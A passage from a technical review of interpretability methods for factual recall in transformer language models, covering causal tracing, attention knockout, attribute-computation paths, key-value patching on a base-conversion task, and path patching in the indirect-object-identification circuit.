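| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 31.32% | 15 | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8 | 10.82% | 3 | 89.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4 | 8.25% | 4 | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 | −0.14% | 5 | 83.60% |

Qwen does not stand out on these figures alone. It loses more than GPT-2 XL when its MLPs are severed, and about as much as LLaMA when its attention is severed.

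The Gini coefficient can't show which module matters more, though Choe and colleagues cite it as support for the key role of attention. It measures how unevenly an effect is distributed across layers, regardless of the effect's total size, so doubling every layer's effect would leave it unchanged. A module with a small total effect gets a high score if that effect is concentrated in one layer.

### The knockout test

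In the third test, Choe and colleagues used an ordinary run, without noise. They set a module's output at the last subject token to zero in a window of five consecutive layers, then moved the window up through the network.

They also changed the outcome measure. From Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, they collected words that a model might plausibly associate with it. They then measured what share of the model's 50 most probable next tokens matched one of these words in meaning, using a separate model to score word similarity. The cut-off was a similarity of 0.7, which accepts "laptop" for "computer" (0.71) but rejects "cinema" for "movie" (0.68). The resulting "objects rate" shows whether the model still predicts words related to the subject, but not whether it gets the particular fact right.

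In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, blocking early MLPs lowered this rate substantially. In the two Qwen-based models, blocking early attention also lowered it substantially. Choe and colleagues concluded that knockout tests attention more reliably than severing, which has a "critical limitation" because it fails to suppress attention's influence.

The division between families is less clear across all 17 models. Restoring early attention had a sizeable effect in GPT-2 Large. Restoring attention had no clear effect in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but the model's objects rate fell when Choe and colleagues blocked early attention. Among the DeepSeek models, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version depended on both modules, and the 7-billion version gave inconsistent results.

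### Does severing fail to suppress attention?

Severing replaces a module's output with a stored vector, so nothing from the restored state can pass through that module at that token. This is true of both attention and MLPs, so we still need to explain why blocking attention so completely has so little effect.

Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take other routes when one attention layer is closed, but not when an MLP is closed, because an MLP works on each token separately. The design of the experiments allows two other explanations, but both are inferences from the published results, and no one has tested either on these models.

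The first is that the restored state already contains what earlier attention wrote, which also limited the attention comparison in GPT-2 XL. Suppose that attention in layer 2 copies "Space" to the position of "Needle", and that the model needs the combined name to recall Seattle. Restoring that layer's clean attention output brings the combined name back, and zeroing the output in an ordinary run prevents the copying, so restoration and knockout both have strong effects.

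Severing attention would still show almost no effect, because the restored state either already holds the combined name or leaves attention with only a corrupted "Space" to copy.

Copying within the name accounts for all three tests, but it can't be the full explanation. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token, and early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models. These subjects have no earlier part of the name to copy, so attention at the subject token can only transform that token's own content or read the uncorrupted words before it.

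Single-token subjects would also make severing a fairer test of attention, because no other subject token would be corrupted. Restoring a clean state in a low layer would give the attention layers above it an uncorrupted input, and severing those layers would show whether what they compute from it is important. Choe and colleagues report only restoration results for these prompts.

The second explanation is that parallel routes compensate. If either attention or the MLPs can supply what the answer needs, restoring attention alone will help, but severing attention alone will do little because the MLPs still supply it. This is the OR gate from the toy examples. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found interactions of this general kind between pairs of attention heads and between pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small. For some pairs, intervening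 on both components had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects, and for others it had a smaller one. The experiments measured gender bias, however, so they don't show that Qwen has a spare route for facts.

Compensation also fits the knockout result less well. If the MLPs could fully replace early attention, blocking that attention in an ordinary run should do little damage. Instead, it lowered the objects rate substantially. Partial compensation remains possible, especially because knockout removes five layers at once and may leave fewer substitutes. But the first explanation accounts for the conflict without a hidden backup, and it seems the better one for subjects of several tokens.

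### Grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own query, key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six query heads share each set.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that this sharing concentrates a model's circuits. It compares three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which use standard attention, by removing heads one by one until factual accuracy had fallen by 80%. On facts that every model in a family recalled, this took 50 to 135 removals in Pythia and one in Qwen. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the bottleneck was in layer 0, where removing attention cut accuracy by 97.2% and 92.8%, compared with only 36.4% in the 0.5B model.

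If grouped-query attention caused this, it might also explain why Choe and colleagues found a special role for attention in Qwen. But LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.1-8B also use grouped-query attention, and both showed recall centred on MLPs, so sharing keys and values is not enough to produce the Qwen pattern, though it could contribute. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width and the number of heads, and neither separated the two groups of models. Vocabulary size does separate them, with about 152,000 tokens in the attention-centred models and 50,257 or 128,256 in the MLP-centred ones. But the attention-centred models are all based on Qwen, so the effect of vocabulary size can't be separated from that of other features the family shares. Choe and colleagues doubt that vocabulary size alone explains the pattern, since LLaMA-3.2-1B's vocabulary is closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2 XL's,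 but the model behaves like GPT-2 XL.

Venkatesh didn't test LLaMA, and he acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in attention. He also prompted Qwen with questions and Pythia with sentences to complete. The counts of removed heads aren't quite comparable either, since removing one shared set in Qwen disables six or seven query heads. This explains some, but not most, of the gap between one removal and 50.

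He also ran the same models on indirect object identification, where the model must name the recipient when one of two people gives something to the other. Both names are in the prompt, so the model needs no stored fact. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head was again in layer 0. Removing it made the 1.5B model prefer the wrong name and erased 89.6% of the 7B model's preference for the right one. Since early attention matters this much for such different tasks, it probably prepares the input for later layers in some general way rather than storing facts.

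The peak that Choe and colleagues found at layer 4 may come partly from layer 0. They adapted Meng and colleagues' code, which restores a window of ten layers around the plotted layer. If they kept that window, the value plotted at layer 4 also includes the effect of restoring layer 0. Severing couldn't have detected a contribution from layer 0, because even the lowest restored state includes that layer's attention output.

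### Diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (June 2026), Park and Jo traced factual recall in Qwen2.5-7B with a different set of facts and ten-layer windows. They found an early-attention effect but describe it as secondary, with early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token as the main site. This gives early attention a smaller role in Qwen than Choe and colleagues' summary does. It agrees with the appendix to Choe and colleagues' paper, which reports contributions from both attention and MLPs across the Qwen family.

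Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLPs. Park and Jo edited MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B and succeeded with all 200 facts whose new answer was one token long, and with 95% of those whose new answer was four tokens long. This doesn't show where the model stores the facts, because an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. But it removes much of the practical reason for switching to attention.

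The main purpose of their study was to compare ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which can use the text on both sides of a masked word. To trace such a model, Park and Jo added eight masked tokens after the prompt and measured the probability of the correct answer at the first of them. They expressed each restoration effect as a share of the probability lost to noise:

normalised effect = 100 × [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

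In the diffusion models, the strongest early effect came from the same MLPs at the last subject token, even though letting every token see the whole name could have spread the subject's information differently. The effect was weaker and more diffuse than in the autoregressive models. Among the facts each model was most confident about, it peaked at 85.9% in LLaMA-3-8B and 31.0% in LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size. The peaks were 77.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and 52.6% in Dream, a diffusion model trained from Qwen's weights. The gap persisted when Park and Jo compared facts on which the paired models were equally confident, so lower confidence doesn't explain it.

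They also zeroed ten MLP layers at a time in both diffusion models. They ranked the layers by the resulting damage, and this ranking correlated with the one from restoration at 0.95 and 0.98. Knockout and restoration can therefore give closely matching results for MLPs, which suggests that the problem with attention has to do with how information moves between tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the MLP with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Restoring the output of the whole block therefore doesn't show which expert was responsible. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) restored first the block's output and then a single expert's contribution, with the router's choices held fixed. They measured the change in logit difference, the score of the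 correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per token, restoring the block in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901. Restoring a single expert in that layer raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% of the block's effect, clearly more than the other active experts did. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, restoring the block in layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the most promising expert raised it by only 0.099, less than other active experts did. The pair of experts that the router selected had a larger effect than other pairs, exceeding randomly drawn pairs by 0.303 on average.

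Lu and colleagues restored these outputs at the last token of the prompt, so their results apply to the late site, where the model is about to answer. The results don't show how experts process the subject's name.

### Attribute-computation paths

Whole-module tracing does not make clear how many layers a model needs to retrieve a particular fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) look for small sets of layers that can retrieve a fact on their own. Their standard example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where Merkel is the entity and the answer, "German", is the attribute.

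They define an attribute-computation path as a series of layers that, applied to the entity's representation, lets the model give the correct attribute. The path is minimal if removing any one of its layers stops it from working. A minimal path needn't be the shortest one, and a fact can have several. Each step is a whole layer, with attention and MLP together, so these paths are coarser than the routes through single modules in the toy network.

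The search for a path uses two operations. *Locking* copies the entity's state after one layer into all higher layers, so that no later layer can change it. *Isolating* sends the entity's state directly from one chosen layer to the next chosen layer and fills the skipped layers with states from another prompt. For Merkel, the other prompt is "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". The replacement entity must have the same type, number of tokens and position as the original.

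The procedure for one fact is as follows.

1. Lock the entity's state at each layer in turn, from the bottom up. The lowest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the attribute-sufficient layer, and it marks the furthest point the path may reach.
2. Run the Bill Gates prompt and save the entity's states at every layer.
3. Send Merkel's embedding directly into a higher layer, with Gates's states in all the layers skipped. The jump is valid if the model still answers "German", both when the higher layers run normally and when the state is locked from the attribute-sufficient layer onwards.
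4. Keep the longest valid jump. Use that layer's output as the new starting point and repeat.
5. Stop on reaching the attribute-sufficient layer, or sooner if locking the latest output already gives "German".

In the Merkel example, the attribute-sufficient layer is layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English". A jump to layer 4 works, and the search then jumps from layer 4 to layer 8.

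Filling the skipped layers with Gates's states makes this a demanding test, because later tokens can read from the entity's position at any layer, and whatever they read from a skipped layer concerns the wrong person. Using Gates's states also avoids one problem with severing in GPT-2 XL, where the frozen outputs came from a noisy, meaningless subject.

To find an alternative path for the same fact, Hochman and colleagues repeat the search without the limit from step 1, so the path can extend to the model's last layer. Because the search always selects the longest jump, it tends to find deeper layers that can perform the same function.

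### One fact, several paths

Hochman and colleagues ran the search on LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts with single-token answers that the model gave correctly. The table shows averages, and path length counts the embedding as a step.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed, primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
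| Layers skipped by primary path | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last layer needed, alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped by alternative path | 6.46 | 10.4 |

The model usually finishes processing the entity within the first quarter of its layers. For most facts, this processing takes several layers, which is evidence against the idea that a single layer looks up the answer.

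The term "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen3 better than LLaMA. About two thirds of LLaMA's primary paths use every layer up to the end point, and on average they skip less than one layer. Large jumps occur mostly in the alternative paths. An alternative path can share some layers with the primary path and still count as different, though alternative paths generally use a deeper set of layers.

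In follow-up tests, Hochman and colleagues examined what the end of a path contains. When they let the primary path run and then overwrote all later entity states with those of the other entity, both models answered incorrectly in more than 99% of cases. The state at the end of the path is therefore necessary, but often not sufficient. When they supplied it to all the later layers and gave every earlier layer counterfactual states, LLaMA still failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen3 on 56.05%.

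The missing information must have left the entity's position earlier. For each layer on a path, Hochman and colleagues checked whether later tokens needed to read the correct entity from it, or whether the layer only passed its result to the layers above. Later tokens had to read from at least one layer in 50.1% of primary paths in LLaMA and 63.8% in Qwen3. In around 15% of all paths, they had to read from layer 0, which surprised the researchers because the model should hardly have begun to work out the attribute by then. A trace that restores a single state at the subject token will miss contributions like these.

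Parts of different paths can also work together. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact. At least one such hybrid gave the correct answer for 35.4% of facts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen3. A single layer in one path can do what several layers do in the other, so the layers don't match one to one.

They suggest that this explains why Hase and colleagues found no link between tracing results and editing success. If a fact passes through several transformations, an edit can succeed at any stage the model depends on, wherever the knowledge came from. This is plausible, but Hochman and colleagues didn't edit any facts. A direct test would compare edits inside and outside each fact's path. The difference might be small, since ROME edits succeed almost perfectly at nearly every layer of GPT-J.

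### Paths a model can use and paths it does use

To check whether the counterfactual states had shaped the paths, Hochman and colleagues replaced Bill Gates's states in the skipped layers with the state that had last entered the path. Primary paths barely changed, with an average length of 5.88 in LLaMA compared with 5.91 before. Alternative paths also kept roughly the same length, but they ended deeper, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen3. The number of steps a fact needs thus seems fairly stable, while the location of an alternative path depends partly on the method.

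The search also can't determine how many paths a fact has, because it greedily takes the longest jump at each step and looks for only two paths per fact. Hochman and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on redundancy.

More importantly, the experiments show only that a model can compute the attribute through these deeper layers when an intervention forces it to. It remains unclear whether the model uses them for this in an ordinary run or whether they are leftovers from training. In an ordinary run, layer 14 of LLaMA receives an entity state that usually became sufficient about nine layers earlier. In the search for an alternative path, it may receive a name that only a few layers have processed, so its success shows what it can do with an input it wouldn't normally get.

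Spare paths make it more plausible that Qwen could compensate for severed attention. But Hochman and colleagues skipped whole layers without separating attention from MLPs, so their results can't show which module would take over.

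## Blocking and patching attention between token positions

Severing the MLPs at a token defines a route by the type of module it passes through, but a route can also be defined by the tokens it connects through attention heads. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to find the layers in which a later token has to read from an earlier one during factual recall.

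### Cutting one connection

To turn the match between a query and a key into the attention weight A(i, j), a head adds a mask M(i, j) to their score and applies the softmax function, which makes each row of weights sum to 1:

A(i, j) = softmax over j of [q(i) · k(j) / √d + M(i, j)]

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. In GPT-style models, M is 0 for the current and earlier positions and −∞ for later ones. A score of −∞ gives a weight of zero, which is how these models prevent a token from reading ahead. Attention knockout extends this mask. To stop position r from reading position c in a given layer, the researcher sets

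M(r, c) = −∞ in every head of that layer

The model's parameters and the other scores in that layer stay the same, and other positions can still read c.

The remaining attention weights do change, because they still have to sum to 1. *WISH* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, derives the new weight on any position k outside the blocked set R:

A′(i, k) = A(i, k) / (1 − Σ_{j∈R} A(i, j))

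If the blocked tokens had 60% of a head's attention, blocking them multiplies every other weight by 2.5. The measured drop therefore reflects both the loss of the blocked tokens' contribution and the amplification of the rest.

### What the last token reads, and when

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 CounterFact prompts and GPT-J on 1,199. Each model completes all of its prompts correctly. For example, "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple". They blocked the last token from attending to either the subject's tokens or all the other earlier tokens, which they treated as expressing the relation.

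Blocking attention between two positions in a single layer proves little if the information has already crossed in an earlier layer. Attention was therefore blocked across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and the window was moved up through the network.

Blocking attention from the last token to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 20%), with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the non-subject tokens lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, also in relative terms, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. This order, relation first and subject second, was the same whether or not the prompt began with the subject.

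Some of the damage was unrelated to facts, because blocking attention to the first token of the prompt hurt the prediction in both models regardless of what that token was. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, the largest effect of blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%, and the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J fell from about 20% to less than 5%. Language models often direct a lot of attention to the first token, which is known as an attention sink, and blocking it shifts that attention to tokens that would otherwise receive little. The 40% is probably closer to the subject's own contribution, though it may be slightly too low because the first token is part of the subject in some prompts.

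The two peaks appeared with almost every window size from one layer to 21. The exception was a one-layer window over the relation words in GPT-2 XL, which had no clear effect, so the transfer of the relation probably takes place over several layers.

Geva and colleagues also blocked attention to all the subject's tokens except one. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if the last subject token was among those blocked, but the prediction usually survived if that token was the one left unblocked. This result, obtained without adding noise to the prompt, supports the early site that Meng and colleagues had found by restoring states.

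### Enrichment, transfer and extraction

Geva and colleagues used these and further experiments to develop a three-step account of recall. First, the model enriches the representation of the last subject token with many facts about the subject. Next, information about the relation moves from the other words to the last token of the prompt. Finally, the model uses the relation at that last token to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject representation.

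They measured enrichment by converting the state at the last subject token into a ranking of words, using the same step that turns the model's final state into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then calculated what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Choe and colleagues later based their objects rate on this measure. The share came close to 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's input embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

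Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that token lowered the share of subject-related words at layer 40 by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. This agrees with the MLP-severing result in the same model. However, because the measure counts any word related to the subject, it doesn't show that the MLPs supplied the particular fact.

Geva and colleagues looked for evidence of extraction in what attention adds to the last token. They counted an extraction event whenever the top-ranked word in an attention layer's output matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate for attention outputs to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the non-subject tokens had nearly the same effect.

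At the moment of extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so extraction involves more than copying the most prominent word. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since feeding later attention layers a subject state from an early layer lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early-layer states at the other positions lowered the rate less.

The severing experiment did not settle whether the MLPs supply the fact or only process the subject's name so that attention heads can supply the fact. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had weights that mapped a subject token directly to the answer. They tested these weights on input embeddings, not on the enriched states that the heads receive, so the percentages are approximate. Still, the results are evidence against the view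 that MLPs hold all of a model's factual knowledge.

Hochman and colleagues found cases in which later tokens had to read the entity's position as early as layer 0, so the boundaries between the steps are less clear than the account suggests.

### The same cuts in other models

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-2, three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. It also adapted the experiment to Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. In all of these models, the last token depended on information from the subject in layers somewhat past the middle. The effect of the relation was less consistent, appearing in the earliest layers of GPT-2 but in later layers of the Mamba models.

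Knockout results can be hard to interpret. Endy and colleagues found that blocking the last token from reading itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. The knockout can't have added information about who owns Beats Music. It may have removed a competing signal, or it may have pushed the model into a state in which its probabilities mean little. They don't explain the result.

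In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B with windows of six layers and prompts in six languages. They marked the relation words by hand, which avoids counting every non-subject token as part of the relation. Blocking either the subject or the relation did the most damage in layers 10 to 20, and the pattern was much the same in English and the other languages. This supports both transfers but gives little support to the order found in the GPT models, because the two fall in the same range of layers.

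Information can flow strongly from the subject even when the answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured how much attention from the last token to the subject contributes to the last token's representation in LLaMA-3-8B. This contribution was large in the middle layers both for correct answers and for false answers based on something the model associates with the subject. It was consistently weaker only for false answers without such an association.

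Arithmetic can need far fewer connections. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs for sums of the form A + B + C. In the reduced model, no token receives specific information about the other numbers in the first 15 layers. The last token can then attend to the others only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0), and the calculation has to be finished there without further input from them. This model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. In the full model, blocking the last token's attention to the others in layer 15 alone hurt performance on every arithmetic task tested.

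The same reduced model solved almost none of the sums when they were written as word problems or Python code. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also warns that the effect of a cut depends on the prompt and the layer window. A layer can therefore be called critical only for a type of prompt, not for arithmetic or factual recall in general.

### A task with known intermediate steps

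Attention knockout can show that the last token needs information from the subject, but not whether that information is the finished answer, a description of the subject or something else. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) addressed this problem with a task whose possible intermediate steps are known in advance.

They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. The correct answer is

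y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. In base 16, for example, 200 is 12 sixteens and 8 ones, so the answer is 8 for D = 0 and 12 for D = 1. The formula suggests a calculation in stages: compute B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models from different random seeds, with N from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data. The test prompts list N, B and D in that order, followed by a marker after which the model writes a two-digit answer. The position of D can therefore attend to both N and B, which makes it a natural place to compute the quotient N/B^D before the output positions use it.

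The internal states at D seemed to confirm this. Darade and Thorat used linear probes, regressions that predict a quantity from a model's internal state. The probes scored 1.00 for B^D at layer 0 and 0.96 for the quotient at layer 2, where 1 is perfect prediction. Regressions on the raw values of N, B and D scored only 0.25 and 0.50.

The next experiment blocked attention from the output positions to the position of D in more and more layers, starting from either the first layer or the last.

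| Layers in which the outputs can't read D | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Cutting attention in the upper layers barely lowers accuracy, but adding layer 1 to the cut brings accuracy close to its minimum. Attention in layer 1 reads the state that layer 0 produces, before the quotient is easiest to decode. This counts somewhat against the staged calculation but doesn't rule it out, because the probes could already decode the quotient fairly well from the earliest states.

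### Swapping the keys and values

To find out what the outputs read, Darade and Thorat replaced the information on the connection instead of removing it. An attention head reads a position only through that position's key and value, so swapping these two is enough. The procedure uses two prompts, a source and a donor.

1. Run both prompts normally and save the donor's keys and values at the position of D.
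2. Run the source prompt again. Whenever an output position attends to D, use the donor's key and value there.
3. Keep everything else the output positions read, and their own queries, from the source run. Leave the state at D itself unchanged, so that other positions still see the original.
4. Check whether the model gives the source's answer or the donor's.

With d as the position of D, o as an output position and an asterisk for donor values, each head now computes

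output at o = W_O · [Σ_{j≠d} A′(o, j) · v(j) + A′(o, d) · v*(d)]

where the weights A′ come from the source's query and, at position d, the donor's key k*(d).

In the first test, the source and donor shared N and B but differed in D, and Darade and Thorat patched only layer 1. On average, the models gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and the source's in 25.11%. The share of donor answers varied by seed (81.13%, 79.03% and 42.72%), so layer 1 carries most of the information in two of the models and less in the third.

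The second test patched every layer. Each source now had three donors, and each donor changed just one of the three inputs (N, B or D) in a way that also changed the correct answer. When D differed, the models switched to the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. When N or B differed, all three models kept the source's answer in 100% of cases.

Suppose the source is a request for digit 1 of 200 in base 16, and the donor is the same request for 255. The quotients are 12.5 and about 15.9, so the answers are 12 and 15. If the outputs relied on a quotient from the position of D, the patch should change the answer to 15. But such patches did not change the models' answers, so the outputs use the value of D from this position.

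This conclusion may not hold, because the outputs might not use a quotient from D only because they can also read N directly from its digits. The two routes would then form an OR gate. A further experiment by Darade and Thorat makes it unlikely that the position of D is a complete backup for the direct route. They searched for a small set of connections that could perform the task, keeping those whose removal lowered accuracy. This set included the direct connections from the digits of N to the outputs, so the position of D can't fully replace them.

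The resulting circuit kept about a fifth of the possible connections, counted layer by layer, and was still 93.40% accurate. It carries N, B and D to the output positions along mostly separate routes. The models probably combine the three there, but Darade and Thorat did not work out how. The staged calculation might still happen at the output positions.

### Decodable but unused

Probes could decode the quotient at D partly because of the network's structure. Probes on untrained models also recovered the intermediate quantities well, in some cases almost as well as probes on trained models. Attention mixes N and B into the state at D, and the MLP transforms the mixture, so some direction in the 384-dimensional state may correlate with the quotient even if the model hasn't learned to compute it.

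Training may also create such by-products. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so Darade and Thorat suggest that operations the model learned for the outputs may produce related quantities at other positions. A probe can use any direction in the state, but an attention head receives only the key and value, which are linear projections of the state and can leave out whatever the probe found. Even if the value includes the quotient, later components may not respond to it.

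In language models, too, information can be readable from a state without affecting the answer. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent a country is in and identified a direction in the final token's state that distinguishes the requested countries. The direction was already readable and growing stronger in layers where reversing it did not yet change the continent information that formed later. In this case the model did eventually use the information, so a probe can also correctly identify information the model uses but misidentify the layer where it starts to matter.

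### Damage from the cut itself

Cutting a connection tests whether it is necessary to the model, while patching it tests which differences between two prompts it passes on. A cut can also leave a token with much less context than it ever has in normal use, whereas a patch keeps the connection open and supplies it with a key and value from a real prompt.

Mamidanna and colleagues show that the choice of blocking method can change the conclusion. To stop tokens from sharing specific numbers in the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over other sums that had the same token in the same position. The average retains general context, such as the fact that the prompt is a sum. When they instead used an attention mask that let each token attend only to itself and the first token, the reduced model got every answer wrong. Someone who tried only the mask would have concluded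 that the numbers must mix in the early layers.

Leaving attention to the first token unblocked is a partial remedy. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) lets tokens attend only to themselves and the first token, to keep the model in a reasonably normal state, but this was not enough for these sums. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. If an irrelevant cut does as much damage as the one of interest, the damage is weak evidence about the route.

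Cutting a connection can also improve an answer. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks attention to distracting images in vision-language models and counts how many wrong answers this corrects. A corrected answer is good evidence that the connection contributed to the error, but it doesn't show what information the connection carried.

Patching misses whatever the two prompts share, so Darade and Thorat needed a separate donor for each variable. Their patch also replaced the key and value together, so it doesn't show whether the donor changed how much the outputs attended to D or what they received from it. Patching the key and value separately would distinguish these effects. The result is also still a hybrid, since it combines a query from one prompt with a key from another.

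## Path patching in the indirect-object-identification circuit

Darade and Thorat replaced keys and values together, for every head in a layer at once. The original form of path patching is finer-grained because the researcher picks one attention head as the sender and treats the query, key and value of each later head as separate receivers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, identifies who receives something in a sentence.

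### The task and its corrupted version

The indirect object identification (IOI) task is to name the person who receives something. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). The analysis uses four positions in the prompt: the first "John" (S1), the word after it (S1+1, here "went"), the second "John" (S2) and the final word "to" (END).

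One simple way to solve the task is to find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and answer with the name that is left. To see whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, drawing the names from a list of 100 English first names. Each template has two versions, one with the indirect object first and one with the subject first, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the first name or always choosing the second.

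Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average probability of 49% for the indirect object. The mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the difference measures the choice between Mary and John separately from the model's general tendency to predict a name.

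The corrupted sentences use three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice and neither Mary nor John appears. An internal value from such a sentence therefore lacks information the rule might use about which names are in the original sentence, which one is repeated, and where the repeated name first occurred. Wang and colleagues copy these values into runs on the original sentence, so their method is a form of noising.

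### Four forward passes

Path patching needs a sender, which here is always an attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the clean sentence and store the same outputs.
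3. Run the clean sentence again, but give the sender its corrupted output and freeze every other head at its clean output. Let the MLPs and layer norms (steps that rescale a state before a component reads it) recompute as usual. Record the value each receiver would take under these conditions.
4. Run the clean sentence a final time, with the sender back to normal and nothing frozen. Overwrite only the receivers with the recorded values, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

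Wang and colleagues measure a path's importance by how much the logit difference changes between the second and fourth passes, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Suppose the sender is head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, both counted from 0) and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at END. In the third pass, head 8.6 writes what it would have written for Anna, Peter and Susan, and the experimenter records the query that head 9.9 would form from the altered stream. In the fourth pass, head 8.6 writes its normal output, which all the other components read, but head 9.9 uses the recorded query. Head 9.9 may now attend to different words, and its resulting output continues through the rest of the model.

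With several receivers, the experimenter records a separate value for each in the third pass and uses all of them together in the fourth. If the receivers are the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0, the new query of 10.0 includes the change from the sender but excludes any resulting change in the output of 9.9, because 9.9 was frozen during the third pass.

The first two passes are the same for every sender, so scanning all 144 heads requires repeating only the third and fourth. When the receiver is the final state, the fourth pass only converts the recorded state into logits.

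### Direct paths that run through MLPs

Wang and colleagues call a path direct if it passes through no other attention head. It may still pass through any number of MLPs, because the third pass recomputes them. A change from a head in layer 9 can reach the final state by going through or around each of the MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11, which gives 2³ = 8 routes. From a head in layer 3 to the input of a head in layer 8, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes. Path patching measures all the routes between two such endpoints together, as one path.

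The toy network from the beginning shows the difference this makes. Here h is the sender, y is the receiver, and the attention output a is frozen at its clean value of 2. Changing h from 1 to 0 then gives a recomputed MLP output of max(0, 0 + 2 − 1) = 1, and y falls from 5 to 3. Half of this "direct" loss of 2 comes from h itself and half from the change in the MLP's output. Freezing the MLP as well would reduce the loss to 1.

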